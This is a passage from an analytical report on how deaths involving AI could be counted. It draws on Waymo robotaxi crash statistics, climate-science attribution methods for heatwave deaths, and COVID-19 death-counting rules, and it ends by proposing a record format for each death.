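That is the distance needed if nobody dies. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The US rate was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.2. At 1.2, the two distances fall slightly, to 250 million and 8 billion miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) calls the general problem of measuring such rare events the "curse of rarity".

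Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, but they have been in at least two fatal crashes, so they don't meet the shorter test, which requires a record with no deaths.

Teoh and colleagues provide a more suitable benchmark than the national rate. In the areas and years in which Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure partly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash, so one death can count two or three times. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its roughly 50 million miles in the study, but the human rate predicts only 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

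Applying the same rate to 271.3 million miles gives about six expected fatal crashes. For two observed crashes, the Poisson interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. That range includes six, so the difference could still be due to chance.

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the fleet really is. Let r be the fleet's true rate divided by the human rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, human drivers would have to have roughly this many fatal crashes over the same distance:

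((1.96 + 0.84 × √r) ÷ (1 − r))²

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 0.4 billion |
| 50% | 26 | 1.2 billion |
| 20% | 184 | 8.4 billion |

Waymo's cars drive just over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, an 80% reduction in fatal crashes could be detectable within a year or so. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 40 years, and the software would change many times in that period.

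Deaths may well have fallen as much as serious injuries, since speeding and drunk driving contribute to both, but this is an inference. A fleet could have few moderate crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Fatal crashes in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi

On 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. According to Waymo's account in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV then hit the stationary cars from behind at high speed. The six-car pileup killed one person and injured five. A copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists the death and gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

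That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025) said the robotaxi was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car hit a man and pushed him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, and the crash happened after the period it covers.

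Under Waymo's rules, the San Francisco and Tempe crashes should both count against its cars, so they are probably two of the three serious crashes. Counting them is fair in a comparison of rates, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. It also avoids having to judge fault in thousands of crashes, using police reports for human drivers and the company's account for Waymo's cars.

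The same rule would be a bad way to count deaths to which AI contributed. In San Francisco, the SUV would probably have hit the line of cars whatever vehicle was at the front. The Tempe crash is less clear, because the motorcyclist ran into the Waymo itself, but it would probably have happened anyway if a person had been driving the Waymo and had slowed for the same pedestrian. The Waymo's sensor recordings could help determine whether AI contributed by showing whether the car braked more sharply or stopped in a stranger place than it would have with a human driver.

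### The gross count and the net effect for one fleet

The same 271.3 million miles produce very different totals, depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|
| Gross count of involvement | 3 |
| Gross count of contribution | Between 0 and 3, plus any in which nothing touched the robotaxi |
| Net effect if people would have driven all of those miles | 55 fewer |
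| Net effect if 40% of the miles were extra (an invented share) | 32 fewer |

An incident database could include the three crashes but not the other 55, because those never happened. The three are still worth investigating despite the net benefit, since fixing any software fault that contributed to them would make the fleet even safer.

Less serious crashes give a better idea of how much involvement and contribution differ. Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 64 driverless Waymo crashes that might have been serious enough for a person to call the police. They judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 and possibly in another 5. A system can contribute without being the main contributor, so the software could have contributed to more than 10 of the crashes, but probably to far fewer than 64.

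The last row of the table matters because the comparison assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same distance. Some robotaxi trips may replace a bus ride or a walk, and robotaxis add miles by driving empty to the next passenger, though human taxi drivers do this too. If 40% of the miles would not otherwise have been driven, human drivers would have had about 35 serious crashes over the remaining miles, not 58.

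Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. The true threshold is much higher. With an injury crash rate 18% of the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 5.6 miles (1 ÷ 0.18) for every human mile it replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. More traffic could still reduce the benefit considerably.

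### Objections to Waymo's method

One objection is that Waymo's employees wrote most of the analysis. Waymo publishes its data and cites peer-reviewed papers that use the same method, so outsiders can check the calculations. But they can't easily check the mileage or crash descriptions, which both come from the company.

Another objection is that the human bar is "way too low", as a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline puts it, because average human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this bar does not make a robotaxi safe. Waymo says that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A stricter benchmark would not reverse the result. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, 29 would have been expected, and the three that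 occurred would still be about 90% fewer.

Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers there, and Waymo's crash rate was lower. Waymo says there are still no public data for this comparison across the full range of outcomes.

Waymo also excludes freeways from both the robotaxi and human crash rates because, it says, it has too few freeway miles to compare. This avoids one distortion, since people crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, but the results do not apply to freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a related concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

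Excluding crashes in which the robotaxi made no contact matters more for attribution. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars collide while avoiding it, the operator may have to report the crash to NHTSA. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact. It also leaves out legally parked robotaxis, since police data treat a parked car as an object. Both exclusions make the robotaxi and human data more comparable. But a count of all harms to which robotaxis contributed would need to include the crashes without robotaxi contact, which may include some of the clearest cases of bad driving by software.

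Empty cars create a different bias, since they have nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had no occupants. In Jang's sample, somebody was injured in 66% of crashes with human drivers and 28% of driverless ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car was occupied. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82% below the benchmark.

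### Independent and insurance studies

The strongest outside check is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

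Only Waymo published enough mileage for a comparison. Its driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (plausible range 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The researchers had to use judgement, but their total of 159 seems reasonable. The federal data record police involvement in slightly more of the 736 crashes, roughly 180. A more serious limitation is that the researchers relied on descriptions written by the operators. When Jang had a language model read such descriptions, it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model, but the researchers read the same kind of text.

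The human benchmark for San Francisco varies widely with the method used. An independent study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, whereas Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and covered the wider urban area. Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under both methods, by 76% in the independent study and 90% in the company's. For crashes of all severities, the independent study found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though its cars had driven very few miles in Austin.

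Insurance claims data doesn't depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Because these were liability claims from other people, they reflect fault more closely than Waymo's crash counts do. Waymo's involvement means the study is not fully independent.

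NAMIC, a trade association, says other insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

### Tesla and other operators

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. Jang found that the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. In the more severe rear-end collisions, automated cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Researchers can't tell from these shares whether an operator's cars crash more often overall, and Waymo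 accounted for 79% of the driverless incidents in the comparison.

Tesla's driverless service is too new to assess. Its cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. At the benchmark rate that Waymo uses, human drivers would have about 0.08 serious crashes over that distance, so a record of no serious crashes would be almost no evidence of safety. Tesla's customers drive much further with driver assistance, but the crash rate over those miles reflects the software and a supervising person together, so it can't show how often the software would have crashed if the person had not intervened.

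## Attribution methods from climate science

Climate scientists have estimated how many people died because of human-caused warming, in one case within weeks of a heatwave. They have to model the counterfactual, an Earth without greenhouse gas emissions, whereas researchers studying Waymo's cars can observe something close to theirs because human drivers use the same streets. If the climate method worked for AI, it could produce a death toll without anyone having to investigate individual deaths.

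### How likely a heatwave was, with and without warming

In event attribution, researchers compare the probability of an extreme weather event in two climates:

1. They define the event, usually as a measurement that passes a threshold.
2. They estimate p₁, the probability of such an event in the present climate.
3. They estimate p₀, its probability in a climate without human-caused warming.
4. They report the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀ and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), which is 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁.

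The FAR is the excess fraction from epidemiology, applied to the chance of an event.

Researchers estimate the probabilities in two main ways. One is to run a climate model many times with human emissions and many times without them, then count how often the event occurs. They can usually do only 10 to 100 runs, which is too few for something that happens once in centuries, so they fit a curve to the results and use the curve's tail to estimate the rare event's probability. The other way is to use weather records to estimate how a region's temperatures have moved with the global average, then calculate how likely the event would be at the global temperature of 1850–1900.

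Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, rework one of the first such studies, on the European heatwave of 2003. They define the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal across Europe. Such a summer comes about once in 125 years with human emissions and once in 1,250 years without them:

p₁ = 1 ÷ 125 = 0.008 and p₀ = 1 ÷ 1,250 = 0.0008

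p₁ ÷ p₀ = 10 and FAR = 1 − 0.0008 ÷ 0.008 = 90%

These figures are illustrative. The modelled ranges were 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and 350 to 2,500 years without them. The lower ends of both ranges give a FAR of 71%, and the upper ends give 60%.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl, who helped develop the bounds on the probability of causation described earlier, is one of the researchers behind the reworked study. It gives the FAR a causal meaning that climate scientists had mostly left vague. The probability of necessary causation is the chance that the heatwave would not have happened without emissions, given that both did happen. The probability of sufficient causation is the chance that emissions would have produced the heatwave, given a world with neither. Under two assumptions, the FAR equals the probability of necessary causation, and the other probability is

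1 − (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.992 ÷ 0.9992 ≈ 0.7%

Emissions were very probably necessary for the 2003 heatwave but far from sufficient, since most summers are not that hot even in a warmer climate. Hannart and colleagues compare this to someone who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but the victim would certainly have been unharmed without it. A court judging the shooter cares about necessity, but a government deciding what to do about future heatwaves also needs to know about sufficiency, because it needs to know what will happen if emissions continue.

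One assumption is that nothing else influences both the emissions and the weather. Climate modellers can guarantee this inside a model because they set the emissions themselves. The other is monotonicity, which here means that warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred. This is a reasonable assumption for heat, but if it is false, the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is only a minimum.

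This reading also counters an old objection, that every weather event has many causes and so none can be attributed to emissions. The objection holds only if a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, and hardly anything would pass that test. Hannart and colleagues also think scientists are often too cautious when they say that emissions made such events more likely but did not cause a particular one. When the probability of causation is 90%, that criticism seems fair.

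### From heatwaves to deaths

Multiplying the deaths in a heatwave by its fraction of attributable risk (FAR) can give a badly wrong estimate of the deaths due to warming. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) found that warming made the June 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States more than 10,000 times as likely, a FAR above 99.99%. (The lower limit of the range was 7 times as likely, a FAR of 86%.) The same heat struck British Columbia, across the Canadian border, where a study described by Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, attributed only 11–15% of the heatwave's deaths to warming.

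The two results are compatible because the FAR is based on the probability of passing a temperature threshold, whereas the number of deaths depends on how hot it got. Without warming, temperatures that high would have been almost impossible, but a heatwave about 3°C cooler could still have happened and would have killed many people.

Researchers therefore add deaths in a separate calculation. A team from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) set out its method in the Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025):

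1. Take a curve for each city and age group that relates daily temperature to the risk of death. An earlier study had estimated these curves from death records up to 2019.
2. Use the curves to calculate heat deaths at the temperatures that actually occurred.
3. Lower each day's temperature by the amount of local warming due to human activity, and calculate the deaths again.
4. Subtract to find the deaths due to warming.

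Suppose that a city usually has 100 deaths a day. On a day that averages 28°C, the relative risk of death is 1.25, and at 26°C it is 1.10. (The figures are invented.) If warming added 2°C, then:

Heat deaths at 28°C: 100 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25) = 20

Heat deaths at 26°C: 100 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 9

The difference is 11 deaths, or 55% of the day's heat deaths.

The team first applied this method to ten days of heat in 12 cities. LSHTM's *First analysis to estimate number of heatwave deaths linked to climate change* (2025) puts the total toll at about 2,300 deaths, compared with 800 in a world without warming. In Milan alone, an estimated 317 deaths were due to warming (Grantham Institute, 2025). The team then covered 854 cities for the whole summer. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis for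 the much hotter summer of 2026.

| Cities | Period | Heat deaths | Due to warming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 June to 2 July 2025 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 65% |
| 854 | June to August 2025 | 24,400 | 16,500 | 68% |
| 854 | June to August 2026 | 50,400 | 32,600 | 65% |

The share of heat deaths attributed to human influence varies a lot between places and events. For the summer of 2003, the first study of this kind attributed 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris to human influence, but only 64 of 315 in London. Barnes and colleagues found that the share tends to fall in the most extreme heat. In the worst two weeks of summer 2026 it fell to 57%, because those days would have been dangerous in any climate. It was highest in countries such as Estonia, where hardly anyone would have died from heat in a cooler version of the summer. A country can therefore have a high share but very few heat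 deaths.

### Modelled deaths and identified people

Friederike Otto, a climate scientist on the team, said the 2025 numbers "represent real people who have lost their lives", according to Insurance Journal's *Climate Change Led to At Least 16,500 Heat Deaths in Europe* (2025). In its report, the team described them more carefully as "estimates of expected heat related mortality rather than actual outcomes". The researchers had no death records for that summer. They calculated how many people would usually die at those temperatures, so the actual deaths did not affect the result.

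Models are still useful because doctors rarely write heat on a death certificate, so a count of certificates would miss most heat deaths. The models have also matched real records fairly well. For the heatwaves of May and June 2026, the team estimated 2,700 deaths in the UK, and the UK Health Security Agency's estimate from death records was 2,877 (Urban Journalism Network's *The most dangerously hot summer that Europe has experienced* (2026)). The match may be less close than it looks, since the title of the agency's report refers only to England. It also supports only the total number of heat deaths, because death records cannot confirm what share of them would have happened in a cooler climate.

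The choice of what to include matters more than the statistical margin of error. The 2025 estimate of 16,500 deaths has a range of about 15,000 to 17,900, but it covers only days hot enough to raise the risk of death. Warming also makes cool summer days less dangerous, especially in northern Europe, and including those days lowers the number to 11,800. The first figure is a gross count and the second is a net effect for summer. A net effect for the whole year would also have to include winter. Using only measured warming, which is stronger in Europe than climate models simulate, gives a higher number of 18,800.

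The curves may also be out of date. They come from deaths up to 2019, so they leave out any later benefit from heat warnings or air conditioning, which could make the totals too high. However, the team used the usual daily number of deaths rather than the higher number on hot days, which probably makes the totals too low.

### Dividing heatwaves among 180 producers

Quilcaille and colleagues traced heatwaves to individual producers of fossil fuels and cement. They started with 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and kept the 213 that passed their statistical checks. Like databases of AI incidents, EM-DAT underreports events in some regions. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, although those regions also have dangerous heat.

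For each of 180 producers, the researchers ran a simplified climate model with all emissions and again without that producer's. The difference is the warming due to that producer. Together the 180 account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, and the largest 14 account for half of that 0.67°C.

Converting warming into a share of a heatwave's probability is harder because the probability does not rise in proportion to the warming. Suppose two producers caused equal amounts of warming, and the yearly chance of a certain heatwave in a hypothetical region is 0.1% without warming, 1% with the warming from one producer and 10% with the warming from both. The total rise is 9.9 percentage points.

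| Calculation for one producer | Change in yearly chance | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its emissions from the full total | 10% to 1%: 9 points | 91% |
| Add its emissions to none | 0.1% to 1%: 0.9 points | 9% |
| Average of the two | 4.95 points | 50% |

Each producer could truthfully put its own share at 9%, and a plaintiff could truthfully put it at 91%. If the same calculation is used for both producers, their shares add up to 18% or 182% instead of 100%. Quilcaille and colleagues used the average of the two calculations, which equals the Shapley share when there are two producers. With 180 producers, the average is only an approximation, so they checked that the parts added up to the whole and dropped one heatwave for which the parts did not.

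The paper found that each producer's emissions made between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely as in the climate of 1850–1900. The count is 53 for the former Soviet Union and 16 for the smallest producer, a company called Elgaugol. The paper interprets this to mean that a producer's "sole emissions" would have made those heatwaves possible. That seems too strong for a small producer, because half of the calculation removes its emissions from a world that everyone else has already warmed, and most of the effect probably comes from that half. Elgaugol's emissions alone would hardly have changed the weather of 1850–1900.

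The result also depends on who is held accountable for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Quilcaille and colleagues assign emissions to the company that produced the fuel, including emissions from customers burning it. Other researchers have assigned emissions to countries or individuals. Each choice is defensible, but adding the results together would count each tonne several times.

### Disputes over events, storylines and evidence in court

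Changing the definition of an event can change the answer completely. When Hannart and colleagues redefined the 2003 heatwave as at least one such summer in 200 years, rather than one in that particular year, the probabilities became about 80% with emissions and 15% without. Emissions were then about 80% likely to be a necessary cause and also about 80% likely to be a sufficient one, compared with 0.7% before. (This treats the climate as constant over the 200 years, which they admit is unrealistic.)

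Researchers also choose the region, the dates and the measure, often after the event. Picking the hottest day in the hottest area makes an event look rarer, much as picking the loop where Elaine Herzberg died made Uber's cars look extremely dangerous. Quilcaille and colleagues limited this choice by using the region and dates in the disaster database. Another team, which defined the 2021 heatwave differently, found that warming had made it at least 150 times as likely. Both teams' ratios imply a FAR above 99%, so the disagreement matters less than it seems.

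Scientists disagree more deeply about which question to answer. The method described so far is the risk-based approach, in which researchers estimate how often events of a given kind occur. In the storyline approach, researchers take a particular weather pattern, such as a mass of trapped hot air, as given and estimate how much hotter warming made it. Supporters of this approach argue that climate models simulate temperature much better than winds, so a risk-based study can miss a real effect. Critics usually reply that a storyline study doesn't address whether warming made the weather pattern itself more or less common.

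The two approaches can give different answers about the same event without contradicting each other. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that it was mainly natural and another that warming had made it much more likely. Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right, because warming had added little to the temperature but had roughly tripled the chance of reaching it. In work on AI, Volvo took the storyline approach when it simulated the Tempe crash with its own braking system switched on, and Waymo's comparison of crash rates is risk-based. The studies of heat deaths combine the two approaches by keeping the summer's day-by-day weather and lowering only the temperature.

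Courts have been cautious with this kind of evidence. Minnerop and Otto, a lawyer and a climate scientist, argue that the but-for test has often proved too strict. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights relaxed it in a case brought by older Swiss women who said that heatwaves endangered them. The women's association did not have to show that the harm would not have occurred but for Switzerland's weak climate policy, only that better measures had a real prospect of reducing it. But the case concerned a government's duties, not damages. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate risks abroad, but rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too small.

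Neither ruling made an emitter pay for a death. Also in May 2025, the daughter of Juliana Leon sued several oil companies for wrongful death. Leon had died of overheating in Seattle during the 2021 heatwave. The FAR for that heatwave is close to 100%, but a court would still need to know whether Leon would have survived if the heat had been about 3°C lower. No single producer added more than 0.18°C to any of the 213 heatwaves, and her survival is unlikely to have depended on so small a difference. Each company, taken alone, might therefore not be a cause of her death under the but-for test, although all of them could be under the NESS test.

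### Would the method work for AI?

Estimating deaths from AI the way researchers estimate deaths from warming would require a measured exposure, a known relation between exposure and harm, and a credible model of the world without AI. This assessment is original analysis, not a finding from the climate literature.

| Harm | Measured exposure | Known relation to harm | Credible world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
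| Robotaxi crashes | Yes, where operators publish mileage | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Mostly: people driving on the same streets |
| Hospital warning software | Yes, in hospital records | Only for programs tested in trials | Yes: the trial's comparison group |
| Automated debt collection | Yes, in government records | No | Partly: slower checks by staff |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Yes, but only companies have the data | No | No |
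| Military targeting | Secret | No | Disputed |

Robotaxis come closest to this approach, because Waymo already compares its crashes with a modelled total for human drivers. A similar estimate could be made for hospital software. In the trial of electrocardiogram warnings described earlier, the death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower with the warnings. If hospitals used the program for a million similar patients, one would expect about 7,000 fewer deaths. That assumes the program works equally well everywhere, which is doubtful for medical software. Each program would also need its own trial, whereas every city experiences the same kind of heat.

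In the Robodebt case, the government knew whom it had sent letters to, and the slower checks that staff had made before were a realistic alternative to compare against. But nobody had measured how much a false debt raises the risk of suicide, so estimating deaths from the number of letters would have been guesswork.

The method is useless for chatbots at present because nobody knows whether they raise or lower the suicide rate overall. The model's output would only reflect the researchers' assumptions. By contrast, heat is known to kill people, and the estimate of Europe's heat deaths in 2025 was uncertain by about 10% either way.

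Researchers would also struggle to find the relation by observing users, since a crisis may well lead someone to use a chatbot, whereas illness does not change a city's temperature. It is also unclear what users would have done without chatbots. Some would have talked to a friend, others would have searched the web, and others would have told nobody. Even a good estimate would soon be out of date, because a company can change how its chatbot responds to suicidal users overnight, whereas heat curves from 2019 are still roughly usable.

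The climate method has another limit, even for robotaxis and hospital software, because it gives only a net effect. On hot days, the net effect is close to the number of people harmed, because additional heat saves very few people. AI systems often save some people and harm others, so their net effect can differ greatly from the number of people harmed.

AI is in some ways easier to study than the climate. Investigators can often rerun software on the same case, and companies can choose at random who gets an update first, whereas nobody can rerun the summer of 2003 without emissions.

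Dividing the harm among developers should usually be easier as well. Carbon dioxide from every producer mixes in one atmosphere, and a tonne does the same damage whoever emitted it. AI deaths mostly involve an identifiable product, so they do not need to be divided by volume, and should not be, because two chatbots with the same number of users could have very different effects on people at risk. Investigators would still have to choose between removing a party from the full total and adding it to none when several companies built one system and a death required faults in two of their products, as in the double miss.

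## Counting rules that would make a death toll meaningful

Modelled estimates don't identify anyone who died, so a toll of individual deaths has to come from counting cases. That requires a rule for deaths with several causes. Health statisticians agreed on such a rule decades ago, and England's COVID-19 death toll shows how much a total can depend on the rule.

### How a death certificate records several causes

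The international death certificate has two parts. In Part 1 the doctor writes a chain of conditions, each caused by the condition on the line below. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) gives the example of someone who tripped on a carpet, broke a hip and died of pneumonia. Coders trace this death back to the trip, because it started the chain.

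Governments agreed in 1948 to base their main tables on this single "underlying cause", according to WHO's *Cause of death*. Because each death has exactly one underlying cause, the totals for all causes add up to the number of deaths. WHO also wants coders to record all the other causes listed on the certificate, so that researchers can study combinations of causes.

The choice of a single cause of death is partly a convention. WHO puts usefulness for public health ahead of medical accuracy, and tells countries not to correct apparent errors in the rules on their own, because their figures would no longer be comparable. In two of its examples, the certificates list the same conditions and differ only in whether the doctor wrote "hip fracture" or "heart failure" first, yet coders trace one death to a trip on the carpet and the other to diseased heart arteries.

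Certificates are much less useful for showing which institutions or machines played a part. In the sepsis case, the doctor would probably not mention the software. Records of killings by US police show how often an institution's role can be left out. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, traced the official records of 991 people on a newspaper's list of police killings. In 55% of the records, no code showed that police were responsible, mainly because the coroner or medical examiner had not mentioned the police.

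### Dying with COVID-19 and dying of it

Until August 2020, Public Health England counted the death of anyone who had ever tested positive for COVID-19. Critics objected that this included people who recovered and were "run over by a bus three months later", as Full Fact's *Changes to government Covid-19 death data won't make a big difference* reports. The agency then introduced two time limits:

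| Rule | Deaths in England by August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Any death after a positive test | 42,072 |
| Death within 60 days of a test, or later with COVID-19 on the certificate | 40,404 |
| Death within 28 days of a test | 36,695 |

The effect was much greater in quiet months. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) gives July's total as 2,086 under the old rule and 574 under the 28-day rule. But the 28-day rule also excluded real COVID-19 deaths. *Behind the headlines* (2020), from the UK Health Security Agency, which later replaced Public Health England, reports that 54% of the excluded deaths had COVID-19 on the death certificate.

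Two totals can also be close while counting different people. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports 177,253 deaths within 28 days of a positive test between March 2020 and December 2022, and 183,618 death certificates that mentioned COVID-19. The totals differ by less than 4%, but more than 30,000 people in the first group had no mention of COVID-19 on their certificates, and nearly 39,000 in the second were missing from the first. Accidental injuries accounted for only 0.5% of the 28-day deaths. Most of the deaths unrelated to COVID-19 were from common conditions such as dementia, heart disease and cancer.

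The 28-day rule also came to measure something different. For much of 2020 and 2021, at least 80% of the deaths counted under it had COVID-19 on the death certificate. During most of 2022, when infection was common but milder, the share was only 40–50%.

As more people use AI, a count of AI involvement would have the same weakness. Suppose a billion people use chatbots every week and 5 in every 1,000 of them die each year from any cause (an invented rate). About 5 million people a year would die within days of using a chatbot, even if chatbots affected nobody's health.

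Counts based on judgement can also change as recording practices change. Seghezzo and colleagues mention that recorded deaths involving MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, rose sharply in 2005 after press coverage and an official instruction to doctors about reporting them. Publicity about AI could similarly make coroners more likely to record AI involvement in a death.

Choosing whether to count deaths by contributing cause or only by underlying cause made less difference for COVID-19. The Office for National Statistics counted 81,795 deaths involving the disease in England and Wales in 2020, and COVID-19 was the underlying cause of 73,766 of them (90%). The gap would probably be much wider for AI, which often contributes by failing to prevent a death that has another underlying cause.

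### Choices that every tally makes

The first choice is what to count as AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025. A broad definition would include Horizon and Robodebt, but also so much ordinary software that the total would reveal little about AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three incident databases and, when screening news reports, excluded spyware and general computer failures unless AI was part of how the system worked. Recording the type of software makes it possible to publish both a narrow and a broad total.

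A short time limit between using a system and dying excludes many coincidental deaths, but also deaths from slow harms. Martin Griffiths, for example, died about four years after unexplained shortfalls became frequent at his Post Office branch. England's 60-day rule is a good model for AI because it counts later deaths if a document supports the link.

The choice between counting involvement and counting contribution is mostly between reliability and meaning. Involvement requires little judgement, so clerks in different countries can record it in the same way, but contribution is closer to what most readers think a death toll measures.

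Counting each death as a whole fits the but-for test, and the count doesn't depend on how many contributors somebody lists. Dividing each death into fractions, such as Shapley shares, is better for combining tolls from several causes.

Deaths from misuse belong in a count of deaths that AI makes possible, but not in a measure of how often products fail. Allmendinger and colleagues classify a case as misuse when someone uses a system against its intended purpose, even if the system works as designed. Giving misuse a separate code lets readers include or exclude those deaths.

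Failure to warn is harder to code. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend before she died. A chatbot designed to alert someone might have saved her. But compared with no chatbot at all, ChatGPT contributed to her death only if she would otherwise have told a person, or if its replies made things worse. Coders therefore have to state which comparison they used.

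A death toll has to count people, because one event can have many victims. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, 24 Amazon workers went to hospital, but Allmendinger and colleagues list the accident as a single incident. Counting events is sensible for an engineer looking for faults, but the result can be very different from the number of harms. The 12 matches for chatbots and self-harm mentioned in the first section implied between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, because two of them described large groups of users or conversations. The OECD monitor's 77 matches shrank to three cases and four harms after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

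Counting every alleged death is quick and covers many cases, but some of the allegations may be false. Counting only deaths with formal findings is more reliable, but those findings take years and exist for few deaths. Allmendinger and colleagues classify a harm alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists overreliance or misleading humanlike design as the primary failure in Sewell Setzer's death, although no court decided what caused it.

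Finally, a report on AI deaths should include both a gross count and a net effect, but a list of victims can supply only the gross count.

### A proposed record for each death

The scheme below is a proposal that combines parts of existing systems, and no regulator or database uses it as a whole. Each person who died gets one record, linked to an event so that readers can count either people or events. The record has three main columns:

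| Column | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Was an AI system in use at the time, or in the 28 days before? Later deaths need a document that supports the link. | Yes, no, unclear |
| Contribution | Would the death probably not have happened if the system had behaved in a stated way? If there had been no such system? | Yes, no, unclear or "jointly", for each comparison |
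| Principal cause | What started the chain of events that led directly to the death? | One answer: an AI system, a person, an institution, an illness or something else |

"Jointly" covers deaths like the one in the busy-nurse case, where neither failure passes the but-for test. The principal cause is assigned by WHO's convention, so a failure to interrupt the chain of events counts as a contribution, not as the principal cause. The principal-cause column is there only to make the totals add up and is not a finding of fault.

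Each answer also carries a grade for the evidence behind it:

- Strong: an investigator with access to the logs or records has published the reasoning.
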